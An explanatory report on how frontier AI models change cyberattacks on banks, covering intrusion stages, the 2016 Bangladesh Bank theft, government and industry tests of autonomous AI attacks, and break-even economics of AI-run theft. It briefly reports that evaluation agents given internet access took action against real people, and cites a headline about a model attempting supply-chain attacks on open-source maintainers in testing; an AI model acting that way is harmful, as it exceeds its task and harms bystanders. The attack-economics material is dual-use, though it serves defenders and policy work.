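# How AI changes cyberattacks on banks and payment systems, and the defence against them

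## How are banks attacked and defended?

A cyberattack on a bank is an attempt to break into, manipulate or disable the computer systems that hold accounts and move money. Attackers use the same methods against payment systems, crypto platforms and financial market infrastructures (the shared systems that make payments and clear and settle trades). Historically, the technical steps of a serious attack needed skilled people. Since 2025, AI models have been able to do a growing part of that work, and banks can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses. How much AI changes attacks and defence depends on which steps were hard without it and what a thief needs besides technical skill.

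### Who attacks, and for what

Financial firms are attacked often, mostly for money. In IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026), finance and insurance account for 27% of all incidents in 2025, just behind manufacturing. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms, covers 3,809 security incidents in the sector over about a year to late 2025. Of these, 1,300 were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents where data is confirmed to have reached someone who should not have had it. Financial gain was a motive in 98% of the breaches and espionage in 3%. These figures count cases and do not measure damage, so a customer file sent to the wrong address counts as much as a year-long state operation.

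Organised criminal groups attack banks for profit. Some forge or divert transfers. Others use ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files, and demand payment to restore them. They often copy customer data first to add pressure. Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims across all industries did not pay, and that the median payment was $139,875.

States have wider aims, such as espionage, disruption and strategic advantage, according to *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Some states also steal, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that state-linked groups targeted crypto firms in particular, according to BDO Malta's *Cyber Threat Landscape in the European Finance Sector*.

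Politically motivated activists, or hacktivists, mostly want to disrupt. Their usual tool is the denial-of-service attack, which floods a bank's website with traffic until customers cannot reach it. Banks were the target in 58% of the hacktivist incidents in ENISA's finance-sector figures for 2023–24, which ABBL's *Cyber threats to European banks* (2025) summarises. Lone operators act for profit, notoriety or ideology. Aldasoro and colleagues also describe a black market in undisclosed software flaws, stolen passwords and ready-made tools. A lone operator with money could therefore buy some of the skill they lacked well before it was available through AI models.

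### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE ATT&CK is the standard vocabulary for describing what attackers do. It is a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from observed attacks. It groups attackers' techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point. The version current since 13 October 2026 contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Intrusions skip some tactics and repeat others, but a theft from a bank runs in roughly the following order.

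An attack begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker maps the bank's staff, suppliers and internet-facing systems. The attacker then prepares malicious software and web addresses, and breaks in, usually by one of three routes. Verizon attributes 22% of finance-sector breaches to flaws in software, 20% to phishing (messages that trick staff into opening a file or giving up a password) and 15% to stolen credentials. IBM uses different categories but also ranks exploitation of internet-facing applications first, at 36%.

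Once inside, the attacker installs a way back in that survives a restart or a changed password, then collects account names and passwords. An intruder who logs in as a real employee is harder to detect, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The attacker uses the stolen credentials to move from the first computer, which is seldom valuable, towards the systems that hold data or send payments, and hides from security tools or disables them along the way. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, cites an average of 29 minutes in 2025 between a criminal's first entry and the first move to another machine.

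The attacker then does the harm by copying data out, encrypting files, or sending payment orders. A thief who has sent money still has to launder it by passing it through accounts and businesses until nobody can trace its origin. ATT&CK covers behaviour on computers and has no tactic for laundering.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft of 2016

One unusually well-documented case includes all of these stages. In February 2016, thieves tried to take close to $1 billion from the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and got away with $81 million. The U.S. Department of Justice blamed a North Korean hacking team in *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The FBI affidavit supporting the charges, which the department also published, gives only the prosecution's side, but much of it is based on forensic analysis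 of the bank's own computers.

The attackers began their reconnaissance in October 2014, sixteen months before the theft, by visiting the websites of Bangladeshi banks. On 29 January 2015 one of them researched cover letters and PDF exploits online. The same day, posing as a job applicant, the attackers sent ten emails with a link to a résumé to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. By March the attackers had a hidden backdoor on the network. Its traffic imitated ordinary encrypted web traffic, which many detection systems ignore.

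The affidavit dates no further steps inside the network for ten months. During that time, in May 2015, someone opened bank accounts in the Philippines in the names of people who did not exist. In January 2016 the attackers installed a second backdoor, which ran in a computer's memory and erased most of its traces from the disk. They also recorded keystrokes to capture logins, according to The Business Standard's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*. On 29 January they reached the server that connected the bank to SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks send one another payment instructions. They tried to log in at least four times, once using the name of a South American currency exchange, probably because they were attacking that firm at the same time and mixed up the two.

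On 4 February, the day before the Bangladeshi weekend, the attackers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders totalling $951 million. The orders were technically genuine SWIFT messages, since they came from Bangladesh Bank's own system under the credentials of authorised staff. Other malware interfered with the printed confirmations and the message database, where employees might have noticed the orders.

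The New York Fed blocked most of the payment orders and paid five, worth $101 million. Of that, $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where a misspelling of "Foundation" in the recipient's name raised suspicion in time for banks to stop the transfer. The Daily Star's *BB reserve heist* puts the attempted theft at 70 orders worth nearly $1.94 billion, but the FBI's figure fits the lower estimate.

The other $81 million reached the false-name accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines. Remittance firms converted it into pesos, and it then disappeared into Manila's casinos, according to PCIJ (2020), a Philippine centre for investigative journalism. Fortune (2016) reported that $30 million went in cash to a single junket operator, an agent who brings wealthy gamblers to casinos. The Philippine authorities recovered $15 million. A court there convicted an RCBC branch manager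 on eight counts of money laundering, and the Philippine central bank fined RCBC a billion pesos, about $20 million, according to Quadir and Rocha of Reuters. In 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of the full $81 million from RCBC, the Bangladeshi news agency BSS reported. The order seems to have produced no money so far. The news site bdnews24.com reported that about $66 million was still missing in November 2026, when Bangladeshi police missed the deadline for their report on the case for the hundredth time.

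The middle stage of this operation needed scarce technical skill. The attackers had to write backdoors that security software would miss, work out the layout of an unfamiliar network, and understand the SWIFT software well enough to forge orders and tamper with the records. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Crisanto and colleagues, says AI can increasingly automate much the same tasks, which used to require specialists. The early stages, which included a fake job application, needed patience more than skill, and the attackers could wait a year. The final stage needed money, accounts ready nine months ahead, and accomplices in a bank branch, a remittance business and the casino trade to move the cash. A language model would have prevented the misspelling of "Foundation", but it is much less clear that it would have helped the attackers find a cooperative branch manager.

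### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

The Bangladesh thieves apparently got in by deceiving staff. The other main way in is through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to break in, and writing a reliable one can be much harder than finding the flaw. A patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, and no patch exists for it.

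Each public vulnerability receives a CVE ("common vulnerabilities and exposures") number and a severity score of up to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that the score is higher if the flaw is easy to exploit, if the attacker needs no special access and if the damage would be severe, with full remote control of a machine as the typical example. A flaw that scores 9 or more is critical. About seven new critical flaws appeared per day in 2018–21, ten in 2022–25 and almost twenty in the weeks after 1 April 2026, though part of that growth reflects more software and more people examining it.

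A score describes the flaw in general. It does not reflect whether attackers are using the flaw, or whether a bank's affected machine faces the internet or sits in a closed-off part of the network. Security teams therefore also check a CISA catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited.

In an orderly disclosure, a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker, sometimes for a reward. The maker releases a patch, usually with a public notice, and each customer then tests and installs it. The researcher and the maker keep the flaw secret at first because releasing the patch lets anyone compare the new program with the old one and see what changed. Every machine still without the patch then becomes an easier target, and many organisations need weeks to install it. Other finders keep the flaw to themselves or sell it on the black market, and the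 maker may first hear of it from a victim.

### Layers of defence

Banks build several layers of defence because they assume that attackers will get past any single one. Central banks and securities regulators set out the usual scheme in their 2016 guidance for financial market infrastructures: identify, protect, detect, respond, recover. A bank first needs an inventory of its systems and the services that depend on them. Protection includes patching software promptly, requiring more than a password to log in, limiting access to what each job requires, and dividing the network into segments so that one infected computer does not give attackers direct access to the payment server. To detect attacks, staff and software monitor logins and network traffic for unusual activity. To respond and recover, the bank isolates infected machines, restores data from clean backups, and follows plans that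 staff have rehearsed.

Payment controls add a further layer of defence through approval by a second person, limits on transfers, daily reconciliation of accounts, and checks by the other banks along a payment's route. In 2016 the attackers got through Bangladesh Bank's own defences and reached the SWIFT server, but controls at other institutions saved some $870 million.

These layers are hard to maintain because a bank controls only part of its technology. Many banks run old core systems that their engineers hesitate to change, since a failed update can stop payments. Banks also rely on open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. This code is in the banks' own programs and in products they buy, and not every bank has a full list of where it is used. Outside companies supply much of the rest, from cloud computing to customer mailings.

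Verizon found that a third party was involved in 34% of the finance sector's breaches. In 2025 attackers used an unpatched firewall flaw to break into Marquis Software Solutions, a marketing and compliance vendor, and stole data on roughly 824,000 consumers at 80 banks and credit unions, according to American Banker's *Unpatched software is now the top way into banks*. The banks and credit unions could not have prevented this theft by patching their own machines.

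The subject became urgent on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its time) that could find vulnerabilities, write exploits for them and carry out multi-step attacks on its own. The need for scarce technical skill had been one of the main limits on who could attack a bank. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, but within weeks its rival OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities. By the middle of April, according to a Reuters report that Aldasoro and colleagues cite, the European Central Bank was preparing to question bankers about the risks of Anthropic's model.

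## How well can AI models carry out an attack on their own?

By November 2026 the best AI models could break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help. In April they had managed this only on a small, weakly defended network, and only in some attempts. None of these networks was modelled on a bank or had a security team that fought back, so the results are better evidence of the models' technical skill than of their chances of successfully attacking a real bank.

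### Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI models can carry out whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

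The company's Windows machines form three separately administered groups, for corporate work, management and research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software on the machines looks for malicious activity. The AI model works as an agent, meaning it has tools to plan and carry out a task in many steps. It starts on a computer that can reach the network, but without a login for the network. Its goal is to take control of the research machines by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gives it no hint of how to do that.

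*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs of the test. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its median run cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure and price use.

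Besides running known hacking tools, both models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired tools of their own. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The NCSC titled its blog post on the advance *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

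AISI reported some weaknesses in its test. A mistake in the router's set-up let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones, so the result is weak evidence of how well they get through a company's outer defences. AISI also switched off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they did not work well in the simulation. This may have made the models' task easier, since the goal was to recover a stored password. The machines also had no patches from September 2026 or later.

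Other choices in the test setup probably held the models back. Zorz reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could each have improved the results.

AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. These are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with attacks. The scores therefore show what the models can do without safeguards, and an ordinary customer would get less help from the models.

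AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' models later. Anthropic released its newest model on 9 November in two versions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 has strong cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the previous version, Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in all of the company's internal cyber tests, but these results cannot be used to rank it against the Astra models.

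### Attacks on real products

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes FrontierCyber, a test that Irregular ran with OpenAI on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model receives a goal that the testers can check, such as running its own code on the target. Unlike a simulated network, which contains only what its builders put into it, these targets have no planted flaws, so the model may have to discover a new one. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

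Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top level, Elite. Human judgement is apparently a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for an AI model, at least below the Elite level.

Along the way GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days. One was in a widely used open-source database system, and the model wrote an exploit that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' JavaScript code. Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such code, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the affected companies and projects.

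GPT-6 Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at long operations, in which it had to plan, adapt and recover from its own failures. Its average success rate across ten such scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and it completed nine of them at least once. It succeeded every time on short, self-contained network attacks, so joining steps together is still harder for it than carrying out each step.

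Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but OpenAI rated the model "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework. OpenAI says that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise attacks that exploit them without step-by-step human direction. AISI says its Zero Energy results support the rating. Both findings can be true if "hardened" is a matter of degree. GPT-6 Astra can defeat a sensibly configured company network and some popular products, but it failed against the best-protected products that Irregular tried.

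The change was fast. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the summer, it reported that the model could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

### From flaw to exploit

The main change in 2026 was that AI models got better at writing exploits. Earlier models could find flaws but rarely turned them into working break-ins. Anthropic measured this with vulnerabilities that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox 147 browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control of the processor in 29 more attempts. Mozilla had patched all of the flaws in the next version.

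Even in newer models, skill at finding flaws does not guarantee equal skill at exploiting them. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. This combination suits a bank's defenders, who can often find and repair a flaw without a finished exploit, while an attacker needs one.

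ExploitGym tests exploit-writing on a larger and more varied set of flaws. Researchers at four institutions, including UC Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, built it with contributions from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Anthropic. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities that have since been patched, many of them in open-source projects and in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of them, or 17%, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. This result is striking because models had almost always failed at this step, but Mythos Preview still failed on more than four out of five known flaws.

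OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a similar test, ExploitBench, but that score can mislead. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, ExploitBench gives the model the known V8 flaw, the patch, the program before and after the repair, and debugging tools. The score also combines five attempts at each flaw, and the flaws are old enough that the model may have read about them in training.

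OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days in the process. The 39% is more relevant to a bank, because many machines still lack patches for recently disclosed flaws.

### AISI's tests in spring 2026

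Much of the public discussion of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 relied on two older kinds of AISI test. One is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model exploits a planted vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a suite of 95 cyber tasks. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts at the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview in 68.6%. The gap is too small to show that GPT-5.5 is better, since AISI had reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview in April. GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task, which requires working out what a program does without its source code, in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI estimated that a human expert could need about 12 hours.

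Capture-the-flag tasks are cheap to run and easy to score, but each covers only a fragment of an attack. Ghanem (2025) criticised them in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* for being unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid. AISI built its cyber ranges for these reasons.

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs machinery in a plant. In both tests, the attacker starts with a foothold in the network. The models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI thinks they would have done still better with more.

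Long chains of steps are hard because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would finish only about 19% of its runs (0.95^32). At 98% per step, it would finish about 52%. Real agents can retry, and some steps are harder than others, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can turn an occasional success into a regular one.

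In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. In the same report, GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones rose to 3 of 10. Anthropic had not announced a new model between the two Mythos Preview tests, so a score can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

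### How fast the ability is growing

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

AISI assigns each task in a suite of short, self-contained exercises the time that an expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then gives each AI model 2.5 million tokens per task and uses the model's successes and failures to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the time horizon was 16 minutes. Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. On this curve, the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months.

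At the eight-month doubling time that AISI estimated in November 2025, the time horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year. At its newer estimate of 4.7 months, it would grow almost sixfold. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI derived from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks.

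The upper end of the scale is much less certain. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human timings for any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time within the token limit, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. AISI can't use the suite to measure the full ability of a model that finds every task this easy.

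Both models were clearly ahead of the trend. If the length of the tasks that models can solve doubles every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 23 months. Mythos Preview was reliably solving eight-hour tasks in spring 2026, well under a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out. AISI could not tell at the time whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. The Astra models' results make a single jump less likely, although Zero Energy does not fit on the same scale.

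Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal evaluations in 2025, and a later comparison found a narrower gap. AISI warned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If they matched those jumps within six months, anyone would be able to download a model as capable as April's Mythos Preview by the autumn of 2026.

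### Defenders, alarms and bank systems

AISI's spring ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but no security operations centre (the team that watches for alerts) and no human or AI responding to incidents. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore had a median of 15.4 hours to experiment undisturbed. At a bank with a competent security team, one good alert in that time could have led someone to isolate the machine or cancel the stolen login.

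Some evidence suggests that the models are weaker at staying hidden than at other parts of an attack. On the evasion tasks in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Evasion was the only area where the newer model had hardly improved.

In *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, the security company Alias Robotics tested AI attackers against an automated defender that closed ports and changed network rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to 0% in several military-grade configurations, but only to 55% in the configuration where the defender did worst. The company uses these results to promote its own software, so they need independent confirmation.

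More realistic tests can put real people at risk. During a cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a few runs they took action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests after reporting this in August 2026 and resumed most evaluations around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

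The ranges are also smaller and newer than a bank's network. Zero Energy has no real users and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins. It also lacks the old systems, forgotten accounts and hurried exceptions to the rules that build up in a real network. These differences could bias the results in either direction. A large bank has more layers of defence and more people watching them, but any of these accumulated weaknesses might give an intruder an easier way in than Zero Energy did.

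The three ranges also contain no mainframe, the type of large central computer on which many banks keep their accounts, and no server for payment messages. Cooling Tower is the closest substitute, since it ends in specialised equipment that ordinary office networks do not have. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 failed there in the ordinary IT steps, before it reached the control system, so its failure does not show how it would handle unfamiliar equipment. Mythos Preview's three successes there suggest that a model can sometimes handle such equipment.

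AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model could get as far into a network as the thieves who reached Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT server, but not whether it could then forge payment orders and tamper with the records, as they did.

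## What does an AI-run attack cost, and when does it pay?

The computing for an AI-run attack has become cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy cost $168. Such a low cost would make little difference to a thief who hopes to take millions from a large bank. It matters more to a thief who goes after many small targets, because the cost of skilled labour used to make most of them unprofitable.

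### What one attempt costs

In July 2026, Aldasoro and other economists at the Bank for International Settlements estimated the cost of an attack from the prices that AI companies charge. They put a full attack chain at about 100 million tokens. On Mythos Preview that would cost $5,000 to $10,000, depending on how many of the tokens are output, which costs more than the input the model reads. The same attack would cost roughly $1,000 to $2,000 on Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 or GPT-5.5, and could cost as little as $50 to $100 on cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek.

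According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, a 100-million-token run on its cyber ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. From their makers' advertised prices, the institute estimated $46 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures probably overstate the prices, and they make the cheapest models look more useful than they are.

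Caching probably explains most of the gap. At each step, an AI agent sends the model the history of the job so far. Providers store that text and charge much less for reading it again. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *CyberChainBench* that stored text made up more than 90% of the input for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on exploit-writing tasks. Aldasoro and colleagues don't mention this discount.

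The figure of 100 million tokens may reflect a test limit more than what an attack needs, because it matches AISI's cap on a single attempt. Models do better with a larger token budget, so an attacker can pay for a better chance of success. The writer Drew Breunig, whom Willison (2026) quotes, therefore argues that defenders must spend more tokens than attackers do.

The cheapest models had not been shown to complete a whole attack. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who spends $1.19 on a run that stops partway steals nothing. But cheap models do save money on easier work. On short tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

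An attacker may not have to pay by the token, because subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, start at about $20 a month. Crisanto and colleagues cite an estimate that Claude Code carried out 75% of the remote hacking when a single attacker breached nine Mexican government agencies in the winter of 2025–26.

### What one success costs

An attacker pays for the tokens even when an attempt fails. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts per success on average, at an average cost of *c*/*p*. AISI reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, so at the BIS prices each success cost about $8,300 to $16,700. GPT-5.5 succeeded half as often but cost a fifth as much per attempt, which brought the cost of a success down to about $3,300 to $6,700.

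AISI's bills suggest much lower costs. If Mythos Preview also cost five times as much as Opus in AISI's tests, a run would cost about $425 and a success about $700. The Astra figure of $168 per run is more recent and doesn't rely on that assumption. Every run succeeded, so a success also cost about $168, and Zero Energy is a much better-protected network than The Last Ones.

A human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. At the salary of $30,000 a year that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes for a cyber professional in Russia, and with 2,000 working hours in a year, those 20 hours would cost about $300. Mythos Preview at the BIS prices was 28 to 56 times as expensive as the human expert, while Astra is cheaper, and on a harder network. Price is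 only part of the advantage, because a gang could start fifty copies of a model but would struggle to hire fifty experts for a weekend.

These figures leave out some of a real attacker's costs. A criminal would first have to obtain the foothold that AISI gives the model on The Last Ones, and would need either a way around Astra's safeguards or an open-weight model of similar ability. A failed attempt may also alert the bank's staff and make the next one harder. In that case, the simple *c*/*p* calculation understates the cost of breaking into one particular bank, though it still suits an attacker who tries another victim after each failure.

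### When an attack pays

For a thief, an attack is worth trying if the expected takings are larger than the costs:

*p* × *L* × (1 − *f*) > *c* + *k*

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds in stealing money. It must be lower than the completion rates in AISI's tests, because an attacker who controls a network still has to get a payment through. *L* is the amount stolen, and *f* is the share of it that the thief loses to launderers, accomplices, and banks or courts that recover the money. In the Bangladesh Bank case *f* was at least 18.5%, since the Philippine authorities recovered $15 million of the $81 million, and the people who moved the cash presumably took a cut as well.

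*c* is the cost of compute, either what an AI company charges or what it costs to run an open-weight model. *k* covers all other costs, such as stolen passwords, accounts in false names, the gang's time and some allowance for the risk of prison.

A thief can have a model write an exploit, which adds to *c*, or buy one, which adds to *k*. Black-market prices are hard to observe, but reliability affects what an exploit is worth. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, point out that a buyer may get only one chance to use it. They describe a browser flaw for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, whereas one written by Mythos Preview worked almost every time.

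On the legal market, companies pay researchers rewards, called bug bounties, for reporting flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues note that most bounty programmes are cutting their payouts now that AI models can find flaws. Smaller payouts give people who find flaws more reason to sell them elsewhere. But black-market prices should also fall if flaws become cheap to find.

The break-even condition also shows how good a defence must be to make attacks unprofitable. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which an attack pays if *b* × (1 − *d*) is greater than its cost, where *b* is the benefit of a successful attack and *d* is the chance that the defence blocks it. Attacks stop paying once *d* reaches 1 − cost/*b*, so as attacks get cheaper, the defence has to block a larger share of them.

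All of this applies to thieves. A state that wants to disrupt a payment system has no stolen money to launder and may accept a large loss on the attack.

### A large target and a small one

Suppose a gang tries to steal $20 million from a large bank through forged payments. It has a 1% chance of success, would lose half the money to laundering, and spends $50,000 on accounts and accomplices. These numbers are invented, but they reflect how much such a theft needs besides computing.

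For a small target, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives figures for a ten-person ransomware gang that attacks 200 victims a year, succeeds 6.4% of the time and collects $165,000 per success. The gang pays about 20% of that to the operator who rents it the ransomware, and this share can stand in for *f*. The paper's estimate of the members' earnings implies other expenses of roughly $1,000 per attack. Valuing each member's time at $30,000 a year adds $1,500 per attack, so *k* is about $2,500. The victims are not all financial firms, but a small credit union could be one of them.

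The table compares the two attacks at the top BIS price for Mythos Preview and at the price of Astra's median run.

| | Large bank | Small credit union |
|---|---|---|
| Loot (*L*) | $20,000,000 | $165,000 |
| Chance of success (*p*) | 1% | 6.4% |
| Share lost afterwards (*f*) | 50% | 20% |
| Expected takings | $100,000 | $8,448 |
| Other costs (*k*) | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| Expected profit if compute costs $10,000 | $40,000 | −$4,052 |
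| Expected profit if compute costs $168 | $49,832 | $5,780 |

The attack on the large bank is profitable at either compute price. Cheaper compute raises the profit by about a quarter, whereas raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% would add $100,000, so the model's capability matters more than the price of compute. The attack on the credit union is profitable only if compute costs less than about $5,900.

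Cheaper compute also makes smaller victims profitable to attack. If compute costs $10,000 and the gang's other figures stay the same, an attack is profitable only if the victim would pay more than about $244,000. At $168, that threshold falls to about $52,000. The credit union's defences would then have to block about 98% of attacks to make them unprofitable, up from about 91% when compute costs $10,000. For the large bank, the figure is above 99% at either price.

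Further price cuts would change little, because by then almost all of the cost is *k*. Even free compute would lower the limit only from $52,000 to $49,000. The next large change would require either a higher success rate or AI that replaces the gang's own work, such as choosing victims and negotiating ransoms.

The result for the small target depends heavily on whether victims pay. In the calculation, the gang earns $165,000 from every successful attack. If it earns that much only when the victim pays, and 69% refuse, as in the cases Verizon collected, its expected takings fall to about $2,600. The gang would then roughly break even at $168. Good backups can therefore make a credit union a poor target even if it cannot keep every intruder out.

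### Many victims at once

The table treats each attack separately, but some costs arise only once. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing the exploit. A $100,000 exploit costs one cent per user if the program has 10 million users, but $10 per user if it has 10,000. Less popular software is usually easier to attack, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals have concentrated on popular products.

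A program that only a few dozen small banks use was seldom worth an expert's time, even if it was full of flaws, and this probably gave those banks some protection. They lose that protection if a model can search the program for a few dollars.

Carlini and colleagues also argue that attackers have had to choose between studying one rich victim closely and treating thousands of victims the same way. Ransomware encrypts every victim's files because attackers don't have time to work out what each victim would pay most to protect. A language model can read each victim's files and adapt the demand, which raises *L* as well as lowering costs.

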